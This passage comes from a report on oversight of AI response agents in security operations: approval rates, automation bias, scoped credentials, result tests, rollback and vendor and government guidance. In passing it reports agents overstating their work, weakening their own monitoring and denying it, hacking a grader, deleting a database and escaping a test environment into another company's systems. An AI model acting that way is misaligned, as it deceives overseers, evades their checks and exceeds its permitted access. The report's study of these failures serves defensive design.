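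The verdict may not account for the whole 29-point difference. In the Aware group, the missed attack always came after the five emails marked malicious, while in the Control group it could appear anywhere. A comparison with the Blind group could separate the effect of order from the effect of the verdict, but Bono does not report the Blind group's error rates. Some deference was also reasonable, because the analysts knew that 95% of these verdicts were correct.

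Bono concludes from the small difference on false alarms that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the result is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 13 points less agreement with the agent to 25 points more. The Control group also judged 48% of the false-alarm emails malicious without any advice, so an approver may fail to stop a wrong action simply because the case is hard.

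### Whether people should recheck harmless verdicts

Microsoft's product closes reports that the agent considers harmless, so analysts review only the rest. Bono calculated that analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group on the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes. The figure fell to 3.1 times if 20% of emails were malicious, the agent caught 80% of those, and 80% of the emails it labeled malicious actually were. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reviewing the emails that the agent had closed, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

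The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right, rose by 77% with the perfect agent and 48% with the less accurate one. Bono concludes that people should not recheck "harmless" verdicts, because reviewers tend to agree with the agent and the review takes time.

The trial's own figures support this conclusion only if the agent misses few attacks. If the agent flags 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, they catch 70% overall. Analysts who also reviewed the other 20% would catch 54% of them, raising the total to 81%. The review would have a cost. In a batch of 20 closed emails containing one attack, it would catch the attack about half the time and raise 2.7 false alarms on average. It would take about 36 minutes, at 1.8 minutes per email. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but nobody could examine an email's files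 in two seconds, so they are almost certainly minutes.)

That works out at about 67 minutes of work for each extra attack caught. The extra work would be well worth it if missed phishing emails often led to ransomware, but not if other defences stopped nearly all of them. The trial covered only phishing triage, so the results may not carry over to containment decisions, such as whether to disconnect a server.

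### A study that did not test wrong advice

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported more encouraging results in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The 148 participants investigated simulated alerts with or without a tool from Dropzone AI, which supported the study. Those using the tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. Afterwards, 94% of participants said they viewed AI in security more positively.

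The published summary does not describe any test of how analysts responded to wrong AI advice. The study therefore shows that an AI tool can help analysts investigate, but it does not show whether they would stop the tool when it made a mistake. Bono's trial avoided this limitation because it included planted errors.

### When people defer to a machine

Deference to AI varies with the person and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people incorrect AI advice on easy identification tasks. US Military Academy cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, and the general public 18.2%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of experts doing their usual work reported weak automation bias or none. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the result.

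Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-based pay, and they still missed many more attacks when the AI had wrongly judged them harmless. Expertise and incentives therefore don't remove the problem. The research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is mixed on whether time pressure makes it worse, with some studies finding that people rely less on automation when time is short.

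Always asking for approval can also fail when the person knows exactly what the agent wants to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these. Others first set their own rules, mostly choosing "ask", and then allowed 67% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. The tasks were everyday ones, and some of the extra actions may have seemed helpful, so these rates are a poor guide to approvals in a SOC.

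### How many wrong actions an approver would stop

Suppose an agent proposes 100 isolations, 80 of them justified, and an approver accepts and rejects them at the same rates as the Aware group did with "malicious" verdicts. The approver would stop 9 of the 20 wrong isolations but would also refuse 10 of the 80 justified ones. If each review took 2.8 minutes, the time analysts spent on a malicious email, all 100 would take 4.7 hours. If all the requests arrived at once and there was only one approver, the average wait would be about 2 hours 20 minutes.

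Whether this is an improvement depends on the machine. Let p be the share of proposals that are justified, C the cost of a wrong isolation and D the net gain from a justified one. The average value of each policy, ignoring delay, is:

Act without asking: p × D − (1 − p) × C

Ask first: 0.88 × p × D − 0.54 × (1 − p) × C

Never act: 0

For the laptop in the earlier example, C is 1 working day and D is 49. Asking first is the best of the three policies only when between about 1% and 7% of proposals are justified. For the domain controller, C is 2,000 and D is 8,000, and the range is 13% to 49%. Above the range, the approver does more harm by refusing justified isolations than good by stopping wrong ones. Below it, the SOC should reject the proposals without having an analyst review them.

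Delay narrows the range of cases in which asking for human approval is better than acting at once. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker will do all the damage during the wait, asking before acting on the domain controller is better only when fewer than 33% of proposals are justified.

These limits are illustrative because they apply error rates from judging emails to a different decision. An approver would probably examine a request to isolate a domain controller more carefully than a phishing report, and could ask for more evidence instead of refusing. The calculation still supports Microsoft's view that people should review uncertain actions. It also shows that an approver who often refuses good proposals can make the response worse.

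### What an approval request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the content of an approval request affects the reviewer's decision. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoice data into a file and asks permission to send the file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

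Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
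| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The last two designs did equally badly on violations that depended on several earlier steps, with participants approving 7 of 30 in each case. The participants were not security professionals, and real approvers would see far fewer forbidden requests, which could make them less attentive.

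Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, as they did in an experiment cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants judged 82% of alerts correctly with a confidence score and an optional rationale, 78% when the explanation stated what would have changed the AI's recommendation, 71% with a written rationale, and 65% with a confidence score alone. Novices sometimes accepted fluent rationales uncritically. The sample was small, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor.

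For the domain controller, a useful request might contain:

- The exact action and target: full network isolation of one of the company's two domain controllers, with the machine's identifier and owner.
- The evidence, with links to the records: one connection to a suspicious address, which the lookup log attributes to a request from the laptop.
- What is missing or doesn't fit: no sign of unusual programs or logins on the server, and no memory scan yet.
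- The effect: up to 2,000 people may be unable to log in if the second controller can't take over.
- The alternatives: isolate the laptop now, or block only the suspicious connection on the server.
- The deadline, and what will happen if nobody answers.

An approver who read this would probably isolate the laptop but not the server. If the request contained only "Isolate compromised host, confidence 95%", the approver would not see the reason to refuse.

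The agent should not write the factual parts of an approval request, because an attacker who has misled it could also shape what the approver reads. Hossain and colleagues instead used a separate program to record the agent's tool calls and track where each file's contents came from. In a test of 120 forbidden actions, the program missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six more. The request therefore has to show where evidence is missing, and the approver needs to be able to open the original records. The software should also tie the approval to the exact action shown and ask for approval again if any detail changes.

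A refusal also needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can reach the same result another way. If an approver refuses to let the agent isolate the domain controller, the agent should not be able to cut it off by blocking the server's address at the firewall.

### Ways to strengthen approval

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The Control group in Bono's trial gives a rough idea of the benefit. Unaided analysts accepted 48% of the false alarms, compared with 54% for those who saw the agent's verdict, so independent judgement would add little to the approval of isolations. It could help much more with closed alerts. If 5 of 100 closed alerts were attacks, unaided analysts would catch about four, compared with fewer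 than three for those who saw the agent's verdict, but they would also raise about 33 false alarms instead of 13.

A SOC could limit that burden by reserving independent review for the riskiest alerts. In Canale's recommended design, a program sends alerts with high risk scores to analysts, bypassing the language model. In three simulated networks, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts this way, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks it handled. It wrongly closed four attacks in three new simulated networks.

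Requiring two people to agree stops more wrong actions, but also more correct ones. If both had the Aware group's error rates and judged independently, they would stop 14 of the 20 wrong isolations in the earlier example and refuse 18 of the 80 justified ones. For the domain controller, adding the second approver would be worthwhile only if fewer than 37% of proposals were justified, even without counting the extra delay. Two people who read the same misleading request are likely to make the same mistake, so the second should check a different source, for example by calling the server's owner.

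Planted test cases can show whether approvers are still paying attention. A SOC would add wrong proposals to the queue, count how many of them approvers accept, and make sure the software discards them even when approved. Measuring any one approver this way would be slow. If someone stopped 46% of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 68%, so a team would have to pool its results. Frequent tests might also keep people alert by making errors less rare, but neither Bono nor Hossain and colleagues measured this. Hossain and colleagues call for a test with deliberately wrong summaries, which would check whether approvers open the evidence at all.

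Another option is to contain the machine automatically for a short time while a person decides. Suppose the decision takes 30 minutes, with a 10% chance that the attacker would otherwise do all the damage in that time. Isolating the domain controller for half an hour would lose at most 125 working days, one-sixteenth of the loss from isolating it for a full day. With the Aware group's error rates, this would be better than asking first if more than about 6% of proposals were justified.

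The result depends on someone answering. If isolation ends automatically when nobody replies, an attacker can wait for it to end. If it continues, a mistaken isolation could shut down the company's login service overnight. For a laptop, continuing is the safer default, and it would have contained the infected device at Capita while the alert sat unanswered. For a domain controller, the SOC could use partial containment, which is less disruptive, while it waits for a reply, and page a second person well before the time runs out.

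## Limiting an action, testing its result and undoing it

After an approver agrees to isolate a finance laptop, the agent's command can still reach the wrong machine, arrive after circumstances have changed, or do less than the security tool reports. Limits on execution reduce the damage from such failures. Result checks then establish whether the action worked, and rollback reverses it if it did harm.

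### A credential for one action

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that gave access to the whole account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend limiting each credential to the resources, operations and time a task needs. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing the credential only when the agent needs it. A credential for the approved isolation might allow one command on one laptop for five minutes. If the agent then tried to isolate the domain controller, the EDR software would reject the command even if the policy verifier had failed.

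The tool also has to check permission before every action. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent checks its permissions only at start-up, and an attacker who controls one of its components uses them to reach account-management functions. If a security tool offers only broad permissions, the SOC has to rely on the verifier, which holds the credential, to pass on only the approved command.

### Checking the target again

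While a request waits 20 minutes for approval, an administrator may give the laptop to someone else, or the company's second domain controller may fail. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect such changes. They ran 16 operations on a database, including disabling an account and replacing a stolen credential. In most trials, another program changed the data just before the operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless.

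| Check before the operation | Unsafe operations, of all trials | Operations blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Do the conditions hold? (checked in a separate, earlier step) | 45.5% | 0% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has the target's record changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the conditions hold? (checked as part of the operation) | 0% | 0% |

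The last check worked best because the database tested the conditions and performed the operation in a single step, typically in 0.19 milliseconds. Some security tools may not accept conditions with a command, so a SOC would have to check immediately beforehand, which still helps a great deal. The 45.5% figure comes from forcing a change between the check and the operation. When changes came at random times, the separate check let through unsafe operations in at most 0.2% of attempts.

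For the domain controller, the conditions might be that the identifier still belongs to the same machine, the approval has not expired, and the other domain controller is answering login requests. The check catches only problems that somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover, including an expired approval, and the check caught none of them.

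If agents may isolate a domain controller only while a second one is working, two agents that check at the same moment could each find the other controller working and between them isolate both. A shared budget has the same problem. In a similar database test, one program deleted a file record while another added a reference to it. Checking for references during the deletion failed to prevent an unsafe deletion in all 100 overlapping trials. Making both programs wait for the same lock prevented every one.

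The information an agent gets with a refusal also affects whether it retries an unsafe action. Four small open models retried the action 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the record had changed and could see only a possibly outdated copy, compared with 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

### Limiting the number of machines

Agent-Lock's budgets limit how many actions an agent may take, but a single command can affect many machines. An agent could isolate the "Finance laptops" group or disconnect a switch that serves an entire floor. The program that enforces the limit therefore has to identify and count the machines a command will affect.

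Suppose a faulty detection rule marks 600 healthy laptops as compromised within an hour. If each isolation loses one working day, isolating them all would lose 600 working days. A cap of 20 isolations an hour would limit the loss to 20 days if someone noticed the error within the hour. The 2% threshold doesn't protect against this kind of error, because it treats each isolation separately. The 600 alerts could also be real, so when the agent reaches the cap, the software should page a person who can raise the cap quickly.

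A trial on a few machines suits actions intended for many, such as removing a program or installing a patch. If a fault affects a share q of machines, a random trial on n of them will reveal it with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^n

For a fault that affects 10% of machines, a trial on 5 has a 41% chance of revealing it and a trial on 20 has an 88% chance. Choosing at least one machine of each important type would be better than a purely random sample. Somebody also has to look for the right symptom. A trial of the Kaseya quarantine would have been useful only if someone had checked whether the devices stayed online.

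Three ten-minute trial stages would take about as long as the average criminal attacker needs to reach a second machine. Staging therefore suits eradication and hardening better than it suits the first containment of an infected laptop.

### Blocks that expire

An expiry time limits the harm from a block that everyone forgets. The firewall should store the expiry time itself, because an agent that has crashed can't remove the block. Renewing the block should require checking the evidence again, particularly for IP addresses, which may pass from an attacker to an innocent customer.

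Some actions should not be reversed after a fixed time. If an agent disables an account because an attacker has its password, the attacker will still have the password eight hours later. The account should stay disabled until the user has a new password and the SOC has closed all the old sessions, and staff should get a reminder if this takes too long.

### An emergency stop

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and that its permissions be restricted automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Killing the agent's process may not stop commands already queued in other tools, so a stop should also revoke the agent's credentials and cancel those commands. The stop control must not depend on a system the agent can disconnect. Cloudflare's engineers faced this problem when they found that their tool for restoring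 R2 depended on R2.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. An agent that patches a service may shut down every copy, install the patch and start the copies again. If someone stops it after the first step, the service stays off. The SOC therefore needs to know which steps are safe stopping points, and a person or a simple program has to be ready to finish the remaining steps or reverse the completed ones.

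### Three tests of the result

A "success" message may mean only that the EDR server has accepted an isolation request for a laptop that is switched off. Even if the isolation works, the attacker may still have the user's password. Three tests cover the main ways in which a response can fail:

- The threat is gone. The malicious program is not running and cannot restart itself, the stolen password and old sessions no longer work, and a search of other machines finds no sign of the same attack. Where it is safe, a tester should try the attacker's way in again.
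- The service still works. A test account can log in from an ordinary computer and open a shared file, and errors and delays are within the range measured before the incident.
- Monitoring still works. A harmless test event on the machine reaches the SIEM and triggers the expected alert.

The monitoring test should come first, because a broken sensor produces no alerts whether or not an attacker is present. Even with working sensors, a short period without alerts is weak evidence that the attacker is gone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an attacker still has access, and that such an attacker would trigger an alert on 20% of days. After one day without alerts, the chance is still 26%, and after seven it is 8%. A careful attacker would trigger fewer alerts, so the team would need to watch for longer.

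*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents' repairs to IT faults lasted. The researchers gave ten agent configurations 20 faults to repair in running business software. After an agent finished, the software had to handle normal traffic for three minutes. The researchers also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed anything outside the task. The best configuration passed about 64% of its trials.

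Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 966 passed. In 340 of the rest, the service had not recovered when the test began or did not stay healthy, for example because a backlog remained. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings after the correct repair. Agents passed 70% of the time when they made no further changes, compared with 53% when they made more. Agents may have made more changes on harder tasks, but the result supports cancelling an agent's credential as soon as it has carried out the approved action.

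A repair can also leave behind changes that need to be removed. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether a system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two of the 12 tasks. After a security incident, the changes to remove might include a temporary firewall rule or an administrator account created for the repair.

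### Evidence the agent does not control

An agent's account of its own work is a poor substitute for these tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a 2026 study, gives an example from a security tool. A user needed to see all the serious findings, so the agent raised a limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page. The page still requested only 100 findings, because it had its own limit. Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 235 (69.3%) overstated success.

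An agent can also conceal a change to the monitoring itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

The tests should therefore use data that the agent can't write, run on a system it can't change, and follow criteria set before the action. A failed login by a test account is better evidence than the agent's statement that logins work. The testing system also needs protection, because in an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw to run code on the machine that graded its work.

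A failed test can help the agent correct its mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents told only that an outside check had failed corrected a third to a half of their mistakes in one more attempt. Telling them what was wrong worked better than giving them more attempts. A SOC can likewise give the agent the details of a failed login test, provided that a separate program repeats the test afterwards.

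The same separation applies to the audit record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with broad permissions that is asked to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which destroys evidence. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

For each action, the verifier and the security tools should record the request, the evidence, the version of the rules, the approver, the credential, the target's previous state, the exact command and the test results. They should make the first entry before sending the command, so that if no reply arrives, the record still shows the action and that its outcome is unknown. The command may have succeeded even without a reply, so the software should check the target before trying again.

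### Which actions can be undone

*POLAR* (2026) takes its definition of reversibility from automated planning research, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. This definition covers the state of the computers but not the time people lost while the computers were unavailable.

| Action | How to reverse it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Remove the block | Traffic and business during the block |
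| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Working time |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | Working time and open sessions |
| Reset a password | Issue another password | The old password, which should not return |
| Quarantine a file | Put the file back | Working time; dependent software may need repair |
| Restart a machine | None for its memory | Evidence held only in memory |
| Restore a server from backup | Return to a copy made just before | Without that copy, newer data and traces of the attack |
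| Wipe a disk | Restore a full copy, if one exists | Without a copy, everything on the disk |
| Close an alert | Reopen it | Time, and any logs deleted since |

The order of actions can affect what evidence survives. Isolating a laptop first leaves its memory available for collection, whereas restarting it may erase malware that was never written to disk. A SOC should copy the memory and the disk before it wipes a machine. Copying takes time, but the delay is usually less dangerous once the machine is isolated.

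Investigation can destroy evidence too. In one InfraBench task, Gao and colleagues asked agents to recover a damaged database whose latest changes were in a separate file. Opening the database before copying that file could discard the changes. Thirteen of the 18 agent configurations destroyed evidence this way in at least one attempt. A rule that lets agents run "read-only" commands without approval would not prevent this loss if the command changes data as a side effect.

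Software can make some destructive actions reversible. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that moves a file to backup storage when the agent tries to delete it. The system blocks actions it cannot undo. A SOC could similarly keep the old disk and install a clean system on a new one.

### Checkpoints and compensating actions

One way to roll back a system is to restore a saved checkpoint. A checkpoint of a virtual server can cover its files, programs and settings. Restoring it can't recall an email or reverse a command that the server sent to another company. Restoring only the agent's conversation undoes even less, since the changes the agent made to other systems remain.

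The other way to undo an action is with a compensating action, a new command that reverses the earlier action's effect, such as reconnecting an isolated machine. Database researchers described this method in 1987 for long sequences of operations. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

Suppose an agent changes a firewall rule from "allow everyone" to "allow the office", then to "block everyone", saving the previous setting each time. If the agent undoes the latest change first, it restores "allow the office" and then "allow everyone", the original rule. If it undoes the oldest change first, it ends with "allow the office".

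Compensating actions can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a recent system combining both methods assumes every remote change has a compensating action that will succeed. An approver should therefore see the recovery steps in advance, and the SOC should test them where possible. *POLAR* criticises STRATUS because people can inspect its rollback only after the agent has acted.

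A SOC can also write recovery rules before an incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a remedy, and ends the agent's task once it has carried out the remedy. The rules were designed for damage caused by agents, but a SOC could use the same structure for a containment action. For example, isolating a domain controller would trigger a login test. If the test failed, the remedy would be to reconnect the server and block only the suspicious connection. The task would then end, and the software would page an analyst. In *AIR* the agent itself judges whether the check has failed, so a SOC should use the separate login test instead.

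### Undo and retry in STRATUS

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services, not attacks. It saves the current state, runs a repair of up to 20 commands, and then compares the severity of the problem before and after:

severity = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and each w is a weight. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, STRATUS undoes the commands in reverse order. Otherwise it keeps the changes and can try another repair if the fault remains.

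Chen and colleagues prove that severity after each completed or undone repair never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that the undo restores the saved state exactly. It does not cover severity during a repair. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, so users would still experience the worse outage until then.

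The researchers tested the value of undoing on 13 problems, using GPT-4o.

| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone solved one more problem, and undoing the failed repair before retrying solved six more than that. The sample is small and the model is old, but the explanation is plausible, because a failed repair leaves the next attempt with a more complicated fault. In a second set of problems, STRATUS succeeded in eight cases partly because restarting a component happened to remove the test's artificial fault. Restarting an infected machine might similarly stop the visible symptoms without closing the attacker's way in.

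Few studies have measured how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found rollback in 27 and almost no measurements of how well it worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a finding that the same recovery step rescues some runs and disrupts others.

STRATUS's rule would need changes before a SOC could use it. Suppose every weight is 1 and a compromised laptop has two open alerts, so severity is 2. Isolating the laptop leaves both alerts open and takes one machine out of service, which raises severity to 3. The rule would undo the isolation and reconnect the attacker. If the agent instead switched off the alerts, severity would fall to 0 and the rule would keep the change. A SOC's version would have to count the attacker's access toward severity and treat any loss of monitoring as a failure.

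### How a rollback can restore the attacker's access

Restoring a checkpoint brings back everything in it, including weaknesses. Suppose a remote-access server keeps its own list of accounts, and the SOC saves a checkpoint on Monday night. On Tuesday morning, analysts discover that an attacker has been using a stolen password and has created a second account. They change the password and delete the account. At noon, an agent installs a faulty update. Rolling back to Monday night's checkpoint gets the server working again, but it also makes the stolen password valid and restores the attacker's account.

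Cancelled credentials can return in the same way. *ACRFence* (2026) cites a reported problem with HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which single-use tokens reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. Even a technically perfect rollback can cause this. The exact restoration that STRATUS's proof requires would also bring back the attacker's account.

An older checkpoint may predate the attacker's account, but it still contains the flaw that let the attacker in, and restoring it loses more recent work. The SOC should therefore restore the server on an isolated network and use the audit record to find every security change made since the checkpoint. In the example, staff would change the password again, delete the attacker's account, cancel all open sessions and close the original way in. They should run the three result tests and reconnect the server only after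 completing these steps.

Lifting a containment action carries a similar risk. A complaint from the finance laptop's user shows that isolation is disrupting work, but it doesn't show that the laptop is safe to reconnect. If a domain controller has to return to service before the SOC is sure it is safe, the SOC can keep the suspicious connection blocked and watch the server closely. Releasing a machine is a response action too, so the verifier should check it against current evidence and, for a Tier-0 asset, require a person's approval.

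## How products and official guidance divide authority between AI and people

A SOC that uses AI has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Vendors make part of that decision through their products' default settings, and government advice sometimes conflicts with those defaults.

### What Microsoft Defender does without approval

Automatic attack disruption, the Microsoft Defender feature that isolated the device at QNET, groups alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using and contains them without asking anyone. Microsoft gives these examples of its actions:

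| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious device |
| Contain an address (preview) | Stops a device that Defender doesn't manage from reaching those it does |
| Isolate a device (preview) | Blocks most of the device's traffic but keeps its link to the security service |
| Disable a user | Suspends the account in the company's directory |
| Contain a user | Makes protected computers refuse the account's logins, file access and connections |

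Disabling an account locks its owner out of everything that relies on the directory. Containing a user is less disruptive, but it works only on computers that Defender protects, so an attacker with the password might still be able to use a cloud service.

Microsoft leaves investigation, clean-up and the return to service to the SOC. Containment therefore starts automatically and usually lasts until a person decides to end it. Isolation also expires after a time limit, but Microsoft's overview doesn't give its length.

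The system uses AI, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, to decide when to apply these built-in actions. It is therefore more limited than a response agent, which chooses its own steps.

### Defaults and exclusions

Attack disruption is on by default, as Partyka (2024) noted in *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption*. To turn it off completely, an organisation has to open a support case and explain why. SentinelOne's customers, by contrast, had to turn on automatic enforcement themselves.

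Microsoft's customers can exclude particular accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from attack disruption's automated responses, although the company advises against it. The device settings are easy to misread. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels of automation for a group of devices: "Full", three versions of "Semi", and "No automated response". The strictest "Semi" level supposedly requires approval for every remediation action, but Microsoft explains in its setup instructions that attack disruption acts without approval at the "Semi" levels too. The approvals probably apply only to a separate feature that investigates alerts and removes malicious files.

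An administrator could put the domain controllers in a group that "requires approval for all folders" and wrongly expect to be asked before any containment. Only the "No automated response" setting exempts the group from automatic containment, and it also turns off automatic investigation and file removal on those machines.

Exempting the domain controllers may do more harm than good. Defender uses a partial measure on critical servers. In the earlier example, such a measure means losing 100 working days but prevents the loss of 10,000 if an attacker controls the server. Assuming that logins keep working, the measure would be worthwhile even if only one in ten of these actions were justified. In the earlier ransomware attack on a manufacturer, restricting the domain controller helped to stop the encryption, and an exclusion would probably have prevented that restriction.

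Excluding a range of addresses is riskier still, because it exempts every machine in the range, including any that an attacker takes over. An intruder who gains a security administrator's account could also add exclusions, so a SOC should alert on new exclusions.

A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that excluding an account has no effect on responses triggered by a customer's own detection rules. A company could therefore exempt its emergency administrator account from attack disruption and still lose access to it because of a rule one of its analysts wrote.

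The customer's other automation can also undo a justified containment. Some companies run a script that re-enables any current employee's account it finds disabled. Microsoft warns that, during an attack, such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption had disabled.

### Reversal, records and the 99% figure

An analyst can release a device or re-enable a user with a button on the incident page, or from the Action center, which lists both automatic and manual actions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* tells analysts to deal with the risk and finish the investigation before doing either, but mentions no check that would stop them from releasing a device too early.

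The incident page labels each disrupted incident, shows which machines and accounts the system has contained, and can show whether each containment policy is still active. This is enough for an analyst to see what happened and reverse it. However, neither this page nor Microsoft's overview mentions a record of which detector version made the decision. A SOC would need that record to find other decisions affected by the same detector fault.

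Microsoft bases its claim of at least 99% precision for containment on its own classification of past detections as correct or false, using machine learning, evidence from its other products and expert review. It tries new detectors in an audit mode before broad release, then deploys them gradually. The setup instructions don't describe a similar trial mode for customers.

The overview doesn't give the number of actions behind the figure, separate figures for isolating devices and disabling users, or the share of attacks that the system misses. It also sets no maximum number of machines for one incident. An average across all customers can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose Defender takes 10,000 containment actions and 100 are wrong, so its overall precision is 99%. If 50 of those errors were among the 60 actions it took at a company with unusual administration software, its precision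 at that company is 17%.

### Setting approval by the type of alert and the command

D3 Security's SOC product Morpheus AI lets customers divide authority more finely. According to D3 Security's *Security Operations Glossary*, customers set one of four autonomy modes for each class of work. D3 Security describes the mode as a ceiling, under which each command's risk tag determines whether it needs approval.

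A customer could, for example, let the product handle phishing reports on its own but still require approval before it deletes anything. People can override the product at any stage, and it keeps the same record of an incident in every mode. If the product can't obtain the evidence an investigation needs, the case goes to a person.

The tags let a customer require approval for some actions and not others, but the result depends on how the customer assigns them. If "isolate" has the same tag for every target, the laptop and the domain controller get the same approval rule. The tag would need to take into account the asset inventory as well as the command. D3's descriptions are the company's own account of its product, not a test of how well the approvals work.

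### What official bodies advise

The broadest guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems.

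On approval, they recommend that:

- The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval, and don't leave this to the agent.
- A person approves every high-impact action in advance.
- Other agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and both agents and a person approve those with high stakes.
- An uncertain agent stops and refers the case to a person.

Kaddour and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistake, so approval by other agents may add little. Stopping when uncertain can also be unsafe in incident response. An agent that stops halfway through an ordinary software update may do no harm, but one that stops before isolating an infected laptop leaves the attacker connected.

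The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from May 2026, deals with security teams directly and gives AI a larger role. It suggests letting AI run several playbooks at machine speed when many incidents happen at once, with people overseeing high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for a person to review. During recovery, it could start automated repairs, but a person would approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring a system or rolling back data.

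Two of its recommendations seem to conflict. One calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which would include isolating any laptop. The next limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible, which would let an agent isolate a laptop if the organisation had agreed to it beforehand. The second recommendation fits better with the advice on playbooks, because a playbook has to change a system's state to contain an attack.

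The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test. The directorate's notice still encouraged organisations to adopt agents for cyber defence, but advised them to begin with lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. This is less restrictive than the "only low-risk tasks" position in the joint guidance, although the conclusion of that guidance also recommends starting with low-risk tasks and expanding step by step.

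NIST has not finished its guidance on the subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still linked to the preliminary draft and gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI on that page.) Until the profile is ready, NIST's main advice on containment is still its incident response guide, which favours leaving the choice to people.

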